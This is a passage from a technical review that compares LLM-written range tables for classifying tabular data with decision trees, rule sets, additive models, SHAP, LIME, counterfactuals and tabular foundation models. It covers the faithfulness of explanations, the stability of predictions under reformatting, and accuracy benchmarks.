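If 20% of predictions change with the column order, even the best possible ranges can match at most 90% of predictions across both orders. This limit applies to the models as Zhang and colleagues tested them, without a range table in the prompt. Explicit ranges might make an LLM's answers more consistent, but that would need to be tested separately.

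An auditor who looks only at accuracy could miss changes in individual predictions caused by the format. For some models the overall score moved by less than a point, because the changes mostly affected borderline cases, where the old answer was right about as often as the new one. The format still matters to an applicant whose loan application is borderline. The format also affected performance somewhat. A bare array of values, which resembles the comma-separated rows in LML-DAP, was the weakest format for six of the seven models.

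The study also tested whether LLMs can identify which decisions are fragile, which is close to the purpose of an overlap warning. Among the quarter of decisions that the LLMs gave the highest numerical confidence, 22–27% still changed under some rewrite of the table. For the decision models, which return probabilities, the figure was 1–3%. This is a reason to measure uncertainty from a model's outputs rather than rely on its written remarks. Even a good measure of instability would miss many errors, because 17–23% of decisions in row classification and in a second task, spotting unusual rows, were wrong but didn't change under any rewrite.

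Zhang and colleagues didn't rename columns or convert units. Converting both the flower measurements and the ranges from centimetres to millimetres would be a useful test of a range table, since it changes every number without changing any flower's class.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an LLM can give different answers and explanations when run again on the same input. An auditor may therefore be comparing an explanation from one run with a prediction from another.

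### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues found more favourable results. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five other LLMs predicted each model's answer to the second case in a pair, with and without the model's explanation of its answer to the first.

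Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of their errors. The predictors couldn't have scored perfectly, because some models gave inconsistent answers. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations removed 36% of the errors, but even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have removed only 78%.

An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of errors and the substitutes removed 31.7%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that they contain some information specific to the model. But the substitutes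 provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of it didn't require special access to how the model decides.

Between 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them. The rate was about 7% for the larger and newer models. In one example, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that this avoided active intervention. When the sexes were swapped, its answer was to swerve. When the task was to predict income, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had little effect.

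These findings are compatible with the failures to locate boundaries. An explanation of a heart-disease prediction may correctly mention blood pressure, and so help a reader guess the answer for a similar patient, without giving the pressure at which the prediction changes. The researchers also sorted the numeric features into bins such as "between 40 and 50 years old", so the explanations didn't need precise cut-offs.

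Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that LLMs can report some numerical details of how they decide. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which means training them further on new examples, to imitate 100 fictional people. Each person made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute i had a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100, and the person chose the option with the higher score

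ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where oᵢ is the option's rescaled value on that attribute. The training examples contained only choices, never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to report them. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense could not help in guessing the weights, because they were random. For the original models, without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

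Training on correct reports for half of the fictional people raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into them. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variation in the weights unexplained (1 − 0.75²). A weight is also simpler to report than a range, which needs two bounds for each feature and class. Repeating this experiment with random cut-offs instead of random weights would be more informative about range tables.

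Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, also trained LLMs to give more faithful explanations. They used a method that scores each word's influence to construct one-word explanations that were probably faithful, then trained the LLMs on these. Faithfulness improved on all three of their classification tasks, and there were signs of improvement on unfamiliar tasks too. LML-DAP uses ordinary LLMs without this training.

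### Making the answer depend on written steps

In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) changed the order in which the LLM works. They fine-tuned five LLMs to imitate simple classifiers whose rules they knew. These included a seven-level decision tree with random numeric cut-offs and an invented mortgage procedure that checks, for example, whether the loan exceeds 79% of the property's value and whether income is below $110,000.

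In the first version, the LLM gave its answer and its explanation separately. In the second, it first wrote a short code for the outcome of each step, such as "1,0,0,0,1", and then produced the answer and the explanation independently from that code. Across the five LLMs, the results on 200 test cases were:

| Classifier and method | Correct answers | Explanations that reach the correct class | Answer and explanation agree |
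|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric tree, no shared steps | 45–52% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| Numeric tree, shared steps | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |
| Mortgage tree, no shared steps | 81–86.5% | 93.5–99% | 82–87.5% |
| Mortgage tree, shared steps | 97–100% | 97–100% | 100% |

In the first row, the LLMs could work through the cut-offs in an explanation and reach the right class nearly every time, but they didn't apply the rule when they answered directly, and those answers were no better than chance. This is a concern for anyone who audits with a range table, because an auditor who read only the explanations would have thought the classifier was almost perfect.

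When the answer and the explanation shared steps, they agreed almost every time, including when both were wrong. Cahlik and colleagues then flipped some of the written steps of one LLM, Llama 3 8B, and nearly all the changes carried over to both the answer and the explanation. This editing test, of the kind described earlier, is good evidence that the steps determined the answer.

Despite this agreement, the steps were sometimes wrong. On the numeric tree, Llama 3 8B got the first step right in 99.5% of cases but the seventh in 74.5%, as mistakes accumulated. An auditor could at least have found these errors by checking each written step against the cut-offs.

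LML-DAP could use a similar procedure. Before giving a class, the LLM would list the classes whose ranges contain each feature's value. For petals 4.7 cm long, it should write "versicolor, virginica", which code could check instantly. At present, the LLM gives the class first and a reason afterwards. However, the five LLMs here were trained to use the shared steps, and an LLM that only receives instructions might follow its steps less closely.

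### Recovering rules from outside

An auditor can also leave the LLM's own account aside and work out from its behaviour what it uses. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, do this for single features. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on Adult and on a heart-disease dataset, then removed different sets of features from a case and recorded the model's output probabilities. For a set S of remaining features, v(S) is 1 if the probabilities are the same as with the full case, and approaches 0 as they diverge. The score of feature j is

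φⱼ = (mean of v over sets that include j) − (mean of v over sets that exclude j),

which they then rescale so that all the scores for a case sum to 1.

To check the scores, Chaudhary and colleagues removed features one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. The model's confidence in its original answer fell faster than when they removed features at random or in order of their importance to XGBoost. The test somewhat favours the method, since the scoring removes features in the same way.

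On the Adult dataset, the LLM's ranking of features correlated at about 0.65 with XGBoost's. The LLM relied more than XGBoost on descriptive features such as occupation and education, and less on exact numbers such as hours worked per week. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) found a similar pattern with loans. Its LLMs and a conventional tree ensemble shared many of their most important features, including income and interest rate, but the LLMs gave more weight to categories such as home ownership.

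Scores like these can expose a misleading range table. If the table separates two groups of borrowers by income but removing income barely changes the predictions, the income range doesn't describe how the model makes them. The scores can't confirm a particular bound, though, because they measure how much a feature matters, not where its effect begins. They also don't show how features work together. Chaudhary and colleagues tested only one LLM on two datasets.

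In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recover whole rules from a classifier's internal activity. They convert this activity into yes-or-no variables named after words, then fit a short rule to the classifier's predictions. They tested the method on LLMs fine-tuned to classify text, for instance as spam or as positive or negative reviews. Across six two-class tasks, rules with one variable matched 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables matched 88.8%.

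Even in these rules, a variable's name can be only a rough guide to what it detects. For example, the variable "worse" can be active when the word doesn't appear in the text. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't usually provide for their commercial LLMs. It would also need adapting for tables of numbers, where the useful variables might be whether a value is high or low.

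The rules were least reliable on cases the classifiers got wrong, which matter most in a search for errors. On 281 such test cases, the recovered rules gave the same wrong answer as the classifier 66.2% of the time. Random guessing between the two classes would have matched half the time.

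## How do other interpretable methods for tables compare?

The main alternatives to a range table are readable models, which ordinary code runs exactly as written, and methods that explain an opaque model's predictions afterwards.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of comparisons, each on one feature. This tree sorts irises with two of them:

- If petal length is up to 2.45 cm, the flower is a setosa.
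- Otherwise, if petal width is up to 1.75 cm, it is a versicolor.
- Otherwise, it is a virginica.

The tree classifies 144 of the 150 flowers correctly and leaves none undecided, whereas the true ranges leave 26 undecided. The tree's cut-offs were set using these same flowers, so 144 is not a held-out score. Leaving out each flower in turn and refitting both cut-offs gives a held-out score of 143, compared with 112 for the box rule. The refitting uses the usual criterion, Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are on each side of a cut-off.

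The auditor follows two comparisons in the tree to classify the flower with petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm as versicolor. The tree also shows that the answer would change to virginica if the petals were 1.8 cm wide, and that changing the sepal measurements would not affect it.

Four of the tree's six errors are in the region where versicolor and virginica overlap. The other two are virginicas whose petals are unusually narrow but 5.6 and 5.8 cm long. The ranges classify both correctly, because no versicolor in the data has petals longer than 5.1 cm. Adding that limit to the tree as a third comparison raises its score on the same data to 146. A short tree can therefore leave out information that a range table contains.

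Every case in a decision tree ends in exactly one leaf (an endpoint), so no case fits two classes. The ambiguity remains, but a program can show it by printing the class counts in each leaf. The versicolor leaf has 49 versicolors and five virginicas, and the virginica leaf has 45 virginicas and one versicolor. These counts are less specific than a good overlap warning, because a flower with petals of 3.5 cm gets the same counts as one with petals of 5.0 cm.

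Decision trees become hard to read as they grow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limited them to six levels, because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A six-level tree can still have 64 leaves. Standard programs build trees one split at a time and may miss a smaller tree that works equally well. A newer method, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, searches for a provably optimal tree after converting the features to yes-or-no variables.

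### Rule lists and decision sets

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default class at the end. If several rules match a case, the first one determines the class. The Iris tree can be written as a rule list that predicts setosa if petal length is at most 2.45 cm, otherwise virginica if petal width is above 1.75 cm, and versicolor in all other cases.

In an ordered rule list, each rule applies only if no earlier rule matched, so a reader needs the first nine rules to interpret the tenth correctly. The order also affects accuracy, as it does when a program checks the ranges of the Iris classes in sequence.

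The rules of a decision set have no order, so people can read each one separately. But two rules may then match the same case and give different classes, or no rule may match. The method therefore needs a tie-break, such as choosing the rule that was most accurate on the training data, and a default class. Consider these rules for Iris:

- Petal length up to 2.45 cm: setosa.
- Petal length above 2.45 cm and petal width up to 1.75 cm: versicolor.
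- Petal length above 4.95 cm: virginica.

Six flowers match both the versicolor and the virginica rule, and six match none. The virginica rule is right for 44 of the 46 flowers it matches and the versicolor rule for 49 of 54, so ties go to virginica. Flowers that match no rule are also classified as virginica by default. With these additions, the rules classify 146 of the 150 flowers correctly. An auditor who saw only the three rules couldn't predict the result for these 12 flowers.

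Rules cannot conflict if they all predict the same class and all remaining cases get the other. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) build two-class classifiers of this kind in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*. They split each numeric feature at its median, select up to ten features, and compute the logical formula with the fewest errors on the training data. One formula classifies a breast tumour as benign if the first of three measurements is low or if the other two are both low. If both conditions hold, the prediction is still benign.

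### Scoring systems and additive models

In a scoring system, each condition that a case meets adds or subtracts a few points, and the total determines the class. A lender might add two points for a missed payment in the past year and one for a loan larger than a third of annual income, subtract one for five years in the same job, and refuse applicants with two points or more. Conditions that favour different classes offset each other, so the system needs no tie-break. An applicant can check the sum by hand and see which condition would have changed the result. Jaakkola and colleagues note that finding a good set of small whole-number points takes a lot of computing.

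A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature. For two classes, where P is the probability of the positive class, it has the form

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here β₀ is a constant and fⱼ gives the contribution of feature j. In logistic regression, each fⱼ is a straight line. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns more flexible curves by adding up many small trees that each use one feature. It can also include terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of features. The auditor sees a graph for each feature and a coloured grid for each pair, and can read off a case's contributions and add them up to get the model's exact score.

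Additive models can represent some diagonal boundaries that ranges can't. A body mass index of at least 25 means that

ln(weight) − 2 ln(height) ≥ ln 25,

which is a sum of one term per feature. But without pair terms, an additive model can't represent the plant that thrives only in dry shade or wet sun. The scores of the two thriving combinations add up to the same total as those of the two dying ones, because both totals contain dry, wet, sun and shade once each. The thriving scores therefore can't both be higher than the dying ones. A single pair term for moisture and light solves this.

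These graphs can help an auditor look for systematic faults. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to identify people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 US residents. With the same cut-off for everyone, it identified 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. The pair terms showed that the effect of sex on the score depended on age, general health and smoking.

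Removing every term that involved sex reduced the average gap over five runs from 13 percentage points to 4, and adjusting the baseline score for each sex as well reduced it to 1. Using different cut-offs for men and women worked equally well and doesn't require a readable model, so the main advantage of the EBM here was that it showed where the gap came from.

### Feature scores: SHAP and LIME

SHAP assigns each feature a share of the credit for one prediction. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in set S have the values of the case and the program fills in the others from the data. With p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

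φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)!/p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. In words, the program reveals the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when it reveals feature j, and averages this over all possible orders. With two features, there are only two orders:

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

The Iris tree provides an example. Let the output be 1 for versicolor and 0 otherwise, and take the flower with petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm. The tree labels 54 of the 150 flowers versicolor, so v(∅) = 0.36. With the length fixed at 4.7 cm and the width taken from each of the 150 flowers in turn, it answers versicolor 104 times, which gives 0.693. With only the width fixed, it does so 100 times, which gives 0.667. With both fixed, the output is 1. Petal length therefore receives

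½(0.693 − 0.36) + ½(1 − 0.667) = 0.333,

and petal width receives 0.307. Together with the starting value of 0.36, they add up to the output of 1.

This sum is exact, but it doesn't show an auditor that the prediction changes at a width of 1.75 cm. It also depends on combinations of length and width that never occur. In 50 of the 150 cases with the length fixed, the program combined petals 4.7 cm long with a setosa's width of at most 0.6 cm. Another version of SHAP fills in the missing features only from flowers that resemble the case, which gives length and width scores of 0.32 each. Both versions are mathematically correct, so an auditor needs to know which one produced the scores.

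The number of sets doubles with each added feature. For the 22 features of the Mushroom dataset, each Shapley value is a sum of about two million terms. Fast exact methods exist for trees, but for an arbitrary model the program usually estimates the values from a sample of sets.

LIME creates artificial cases near the one it explains, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model that gives the closest cases the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how far the artificial cases spread. If the cases stay within 0.1 cm of the flower's measurements, the Iris tree always predicts versicolor, so every coefficient is zero. With a spread of 0.5 cm, some cases cross the petal width cut-off of 1.75 cm, and LIME attributes the prediction to petal width alone. With a spread of 2.5 cm, some also cross the cut-off for petal length,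 and LIME attributes the prediction to both.

SHAP and LIME can disagree even about a tree with only two comparisons. SHAP gives petal length slightly more credit than petal width because it compares the flower with all irises, a third of which are setosas. LIME with a spread of 0.5 cm gives petal length no credit because no nearby flower is a setosa. A reader who sees only a bar chart labelled "importance" can't tell that the two methods measure different things.

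Explanation methods that rely heavily on artificial cases can also be manipulated. A lender could write a program that rejects real applicants by postcode but detects implausible ones, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and classifies those by income. The explanation would then attribute the decisions to income, although postcode decides every real application.

### Local rules and counterfactuals

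Anchors gives a rule that is sufficient for the prediction, such as "if petal width is from 1.0 to 1.7 cm, the model predicts versicolor". It searches for a short rule whose precision, the share of matching cases that get the same prediction, is probably above a chosen level such as 95%. Such a rule is closer to a range table than the scores from SHAP or LIME are, because the auditor can see which other cases it covers.

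But the precision, too, depends on which cases the program samples. The tree classifies all 54 irises with petals from 1.0 to 1.7 cm wide as versicolor, so the rule has 100% precision on real flowers. If the program samples petal lengths from the whole dataset, regardless of width, a third of them are setosa lengths and the precision falls to 67%. Anchors would then add a condition on petal length that is unnecessary for real flowers.

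Other methods explain a case by training a small decision tree on nearby cases and reading a rule from the tree. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, tested two such methods, LORE and EXPLAN. Both generate artificial cases, which changed the distribution of the data, and the resulting trees had "phantom branches" that covered no real cases. Because the sampling was random, an explainer could also give different rules for the same case when run again. Where the model's boundary was a diagonal line, LORE, EXPLAN and Anchors needed complicated rules to approximate it.

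Bobek and Nalepa developed LUX to avoid these problems, so they have an incentive to show that the problems exist. LUX relies mostly on real cases and allows splits on a weighted sum of features, which can represent a diagonal boundary directly.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the case would have to differ for the prediction to change. For the flower with petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm, widening the petals to 1.8 cm is enough. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed case. Counterfactuals suit a person contesting a decision, and they resemble what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the mobile phone contract case.

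A single counterfactual shows only one point on the other side of the decision boundary. It doesn't show whether a smaller change would have worked, and different changes might be easier for the applicant. Bobek and Nalepa describe two responses. DiCE offers several different counterfactuals, and Actionable Recourse changes only features that a person can alter. A lender can still choose which counterfactuals to show, and could leave out one that reveals the influence of an applicant's postcode.

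### The methods side by side

| Method | Exactness | Feature combinations | Overlap between classes | Reading effort | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range table with an LLM | No guarantee that the model follows it | None, one range per feature | Some cases fit several classes | One row per class | Spotting errors, if the ranges match the data |
| Decision tree | Exact | Along each branch | One leaf per case; counts can show ambiguity | One branch per case | Predicting outputs, finding faults, contesting decisions |
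| Rule list | Exact | Within rules and through their order | First matching rule decides | The matching rule and all earlier ones | Same as a tree, if the list is short |
| Decision set | Exact with its tie-break and default | Within rules | Tie-break decides | Every matching rule | Predicting outputs, finding faults |
| Scoring system | Exact | Only by adding points | Points offset each other | One short sum | Predicting outputs, contesting decisions |
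| Additive model | Exact | By addition, plus any pair terms | Contributions offset each other | One graph per feature or pair | Finding faults, contesting decisions |
| SHAP | Scores add up to the output, but don't give a rule | Divided among the features | Not shown | One number per feature | Seeing which features counted |
| LIME | Approximate | By addition, near one case | Not shown | A few coefficients | Suggesting where to look for faults |
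| Anchors and other local rules | Approximate, usually with an estimated precision | Within the rule | Rules for different cases can conflict | One short rule per case | Predicting outputs for similar cases |
| Counterfactuals | Exact for the changed case, once tested | One changed combination | A small change suggests a borderline case | One changed case | Contesting decisions |

Exactness helps less with spotting errors, because that also requires knowledge of the true classes. The class counts in a decision tree's leaves provide some of that knowledge, as do correct value ranges.

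The comparison also depends on the size of the explanation. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) presents a neural network whose prediction is a weighted sum of learned features. A separate program then looks for a written rule that describes each feature. The rules are short, averaging about two conditions, but a typical credit prediction depends on 19 features and a typical prediction of forest type on 115. The program finds no rule for some features, and the rules it does find only approximate what the network detects. For example, one rule describes unmarried people aged 22 or younger who work at most 32 hours a week, but it covers only 38% of the cases that strongly activate its feature.

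### Do readable models give up accuracy?

Researchers have long disagreed about how interpretable models compare with opaque ones in accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews the debate and cites a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate than single trees and rule lists, but only by a limited margin.

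More recent comparisons suggest that the loss in performance depends on the kind of readable model. Elhadri and colleagues compared single trees with XGBoost on seven datasets and found that the trees' F1 scores were 1.5 to 19 points lower. Logistic regression came within 1.5 points of XGBoost on credit data but was 62 points behind on a dataset about cars. Jaakkola and colleagues' short formulas reached 95.9% accuracy on the breast tumours, compared with 97.1% for XGBoost. On a road-safety dataset, one of their formulas reached 73.2%, while opaque models averaged 83.2%.

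EBMs usually do better than other readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested seven readable classifiers on 79 two-class datasets and found a slight advantage for EBMs. Apart from naive Bayes, which did poorly on most datasets, the others had similar scores. Dataset characteristics such as size and class balance didn't reliably predict which model would do best, so a developer has to try several.

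Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) update the *TabArena* benchmark as new models appear. It rates methods on the Elo scale, where a default random forest (an ensemble of trees) has 1,000 points and a method rated 400 points above another should win 91% of their comparisons. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the November 2026 results for 38 classification datasets. The best EBM entry has 1,302 points and CatBoost, an ensemble of trees similar to XGBoost, has 1,400, so CatBoost should win about 64% of their comparisons. That EBM entry blends several EBMs with different settings, which makes it harder to read than a single EBM. EBM with default settings has 1,245 points.

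The gap to tabular foundation models is much wider. These neural networks learn from a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic, and then classify new cases using the labelled rows as context. This is in-context learning, as in LLMs, but with an architecture designed for tables. TabPFN-3.5, a leading example, has a rating of 1,845 and should beat the best EBM entry about 96% of the time. The Prior Labs team (2026), which developed the model, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* that foundation models and systems that automatically combine many models hold all of TabArena's top ten places. Conventional neural networks still did best on large tables and on tests where the new cases came from later dates or different groups.

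Elo ratings count wins, not their size, and a model that is always 0.1 points better would win every time. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* gives average accuracies on four benchmarks, with at most 1,600 training rows per dataset:

| Benchmark | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 (foundation model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
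| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

EBMs trail CatBoost by at most two points and TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The limit on training rows probably favours foundation models, which perform especially well on small tables.

On some large datasets, the difference nearly vanishes. In the heart-attack study, the EBM had an AUC of 84.3%, compared with 84.4% for both CatBoost and the foundation model TabICL. Removing two features that often follow from a diagnosis (earlier angina or heart disease, and a chest scan) lowered every model's AUC by about five points, far more than the difference between models. The EBM also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

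The closest tested methods to LML-DAP are LLMs with class statistics in the prompt, which lack guarantees and have no accuracy advantage to compensate. Given statistics and similar rows, GPT-OSS-120B scored lower than XGBoost on all four of Liang and colleagues' classification tasks, including loan repayment (F1 of 25.2 against 29.8) and a task based on dating profiles (55.0 against 58.8). A developer who has enough labelled rows to compute reliable ranges could usually train an EBM on them instead.

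### Explaining tabular foundation models

Foundation models are often the most accurate choice, but they are opaque. SHAP and LIME can score their features, but *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) points out that such scores don't reveal the internal mechanisms behind a decision. It examines TabPFN's internal activity and finds evidence of intermediate results when the model does multi-step arithmetic. This is useful to researchers, but it doesn't tell a loan applicant why the model made its decision.

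Several newer designs build an explanation into the prediction. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces ShapPFN, which produces SHAP-like feature contributions along with each prediction. Its average AUC was 84.8%, equal to that of a similar small model without explanations but below TabPFN v2's 87.2%. The contributions determine the prediction, but a neural network computes them, so an auditor can't see why a feature received a particular contribution.

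KernelICL, from *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), predicts with a weighted average of the training labels, so an auditor can see how much each training row counted. Such weights would be a useful addition to LML-DAP, which shows none for the rows it retrieves. On 55 datasets, KernelICL's accuracy was within 0.2% of TabICL's. The later comparison on four benchmarks found larger gaps, with the better version of KernelICL on each benchmark trailing the newer TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points. The weights also don't show why the network treats two rows as similar.

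*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* proposes a third design, TICL³. It fits a simple weighted sum of features to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find similar training rows and adjusts the weights to fit them. The adjusted weights determine the prediction. Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.6 points lower than TabICLv2's. Predicting and explaining each case took 0.027 seconds. Explaining the same model took about 15 seconds per case with LIME and 54 with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model.

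The built-in explanations weren't better on every measure. On four artificial tasks where the relevant features were known, the largest TICL³ weights identified them with an average F1 of 54, compared with 71 for LIME applied to TabICLv2. LIME's scores didn't determine any prediction, so they could be more informative about the data without describing a model more exactly.

Even in TICL³, the visible formula doesn't show everything that affects the answer. A feature with a weight of zero may still influence which training rows count as similar, and so change the weights of the other features. An applicant who changes that feature could therefore get a different decision.

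## What changes when code applies the rules an LLM has written?

In LML-DAP, an LLM writes the range table and an LLM also classifies each case, so an auditor has to test whether the predictions follow the table. This test is largely unnecessary if the LLM only writes the rules and ordinary code applies them. Replay agreement is then 100% by construction, because the classifier makes its predictions by running the rules as code. Shuffling the columns or repeating the request can't change a prediction.

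Code could apply the printed Iris ranges in this way, and use the nearest class average for flowers that fit two classes or none. The table would then be faithful to the classifier, but the classifier would still make mistakes. It would always label the five versicolors that fit only the printed virginica ranges as virginica. But an expert who spotted the mistaken bounds could correct them and know exactly which predictions would change.

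Most published systems are more complex than this. They may have hundreds of rules, or combine the rules with weights, a second model or an LLM that decides whether a condition holds, so the auditor needs more than the text of the rules.

### Conditions with learned weights

FeatLLM, which Lim and Yoon used in their test of cut-offs, has an LLM write something close to a range table. *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) presents the method, which is designed for tasks with very few labelled rows. The first prompt describes the task and the features and includes the rows. The LLM (GPT-3.5) first uses general knowledge to note how each feature probably relates to the task, then writes ten conditions for each class. A condition on a numeric feature is either a comparison with one number or an interval, for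 which the prompt gives the wording "is within range of".

In a second prompt, the LLM turns the conditions into Python code. The code gives each case a 1 for every condition it meets and a 0 for every other. If zₖⱼ is the result for condition j of class k, the score of class k is

sₖ = max(wₖ₁, 0)zₖ₁ + max(wₖ₂, 0)zₖ₂ + … + max(wₖ₁₀, 0)zₖ₁₀,

and its probability is exp(sₖ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all classes. A program learns the weights w from the labelled rows. Because negative weights count as zero, meeting one of a class's conditions can never lower that class's score. FeatLLM repeats the whole procedure 20 times and averages the probabilities.

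A small example shows why the conditions alone no longer give the answer. Take the true petal ranges of versicolor and virginica as four conditions. The flower with petals of 4.7 by 1.6 cm meets all of them. Here are two invented sets of weights:

| Condition | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|
| Versicolor: petal length 3.0–5.1 cm | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Versicolor: petal width 1.0–1.8 cm | 0.6 | 0.6 |
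| Virginica: petal length 4.5–6.9 cm | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Virginica: petal width 1.4–2.5 cm | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Versicolor score** | **1.8** | **1.1** |
| **Virginica score** | **1.3** | **1.7** |

The classifier gives versicolor a probability of 56% with the first weights and virginica 58% with the second. Setosa gets about 10% both times, even though the flower meets none of setosa's conditions, because a score of 0 contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum.

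Anyone who has the weights can reproduce these figures, so the classifier can still be inspected. But with three classes, ten conditions each and 20 repetitions, FeatLLM would produce 600 conditions for Iris, each with its own weight. The auditor should also read the code, because the LLM may translate a condition wrongly. If the code excludes the endpoints of the range from 3.0 to 5.1 cm, the versicolors with the shortest and longest petals no longer meet the condition.

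Some of the conditions are also wrong. Han and colleagues tested how well each condition separated the classes on its own, and on average 79% had an AUC above 50%. The other 21% were no better than chance or pointed in the wrong direction. Among conditions that kept a weight of at least 0.1 after training, 91% had an AUC above 50%.

FeatLLM outperformed both TabLLM, an LLM fine-tuned on the same rows, and logistic regression when labelled data was scarce. With four labelled rows, its average AUC over 11 datasets was 77.9%, compared with 70.3% for TabLLM and 65.5% for logistic regression. With 16 rows, the figures were 80.7%, 76.2% and 76.3%. Simplifying the method lowered its AUC. Counting the conditions equally instead of weighting them lowered it by 1.4 points with four rows and 5.8 points with 32. Running the procedure once instead of 20 times lowered it by 6.5 points on average.

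### One rule at a time

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a system meant to produce a much shorter set of rules. It adapts SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999 that adds one weighted rule per round. SLIPPER finds each rule by a systematic search, whereas CLIPPER has an LLM write it.

In each round, the LLM receives up to 100 labelled rows and writes a short Python function that picks out a cluster of cases from the rarer class. A program scores the function on all the training rows and rejects it if it isn't useful enough. As in SummaryBoost, the program then gives more weight to the rows that the rules so far get wrong. An accepted rule gets the weight

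α = ½ ln((p + ε)/(q + ε)),

where p is the total weight of the matching rows in the rarer class, q is the total weight of the other matching rows, and ε is a small constant, 1/(2n) for n training rows.

In one run on the Adult income data, the first rule matched married people aged 30 or over who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked at least 40 hours a week. With 250 training rows, p was 0.141 and q was 0.016, which gives the rule a weight of 1.04. If 24% of the people in the data earn more than $50,000, every case starts with a score of ½ ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.58, though later rounds can change this default. A positive score means a prediction of more than $50,000. Someone who matches only this rule scores 0.46, while someone who matches no rule stays below zero.

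An auditor can do this sum by hand and see that marital status affects the result. US law prohibits lenders from discriminating on marital status, so an auditor would immediately notice this rule in a credit model.

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight two-class datasets on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, mostly with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. These are the average error rates on the seven larger datasets with 1,200 training rows:

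| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| CLIPPER, 100 rows per round | 22.5% |
| CLIPPER, also given the best single condition for each feature | 21.7% |
| SLIPPER, 100 rows per round | 23.4% |
| SLIPPER, all rows | 22.0% |
| Boosted stumps | 21.7% |

The LLM wrote better rules than the search when both had only 100 rows per round. SLIPPER with access to all 2,000 training rows had a slightly lower error rate than the best version of CLIPPER (21.3% against 21.5%). Boosted stumps, a conventional method that here combines 15 trees with one comparison each, did as well as CLIPPER at 1,200 rows. So the LLM adds little accuracy when there is plenty of data.

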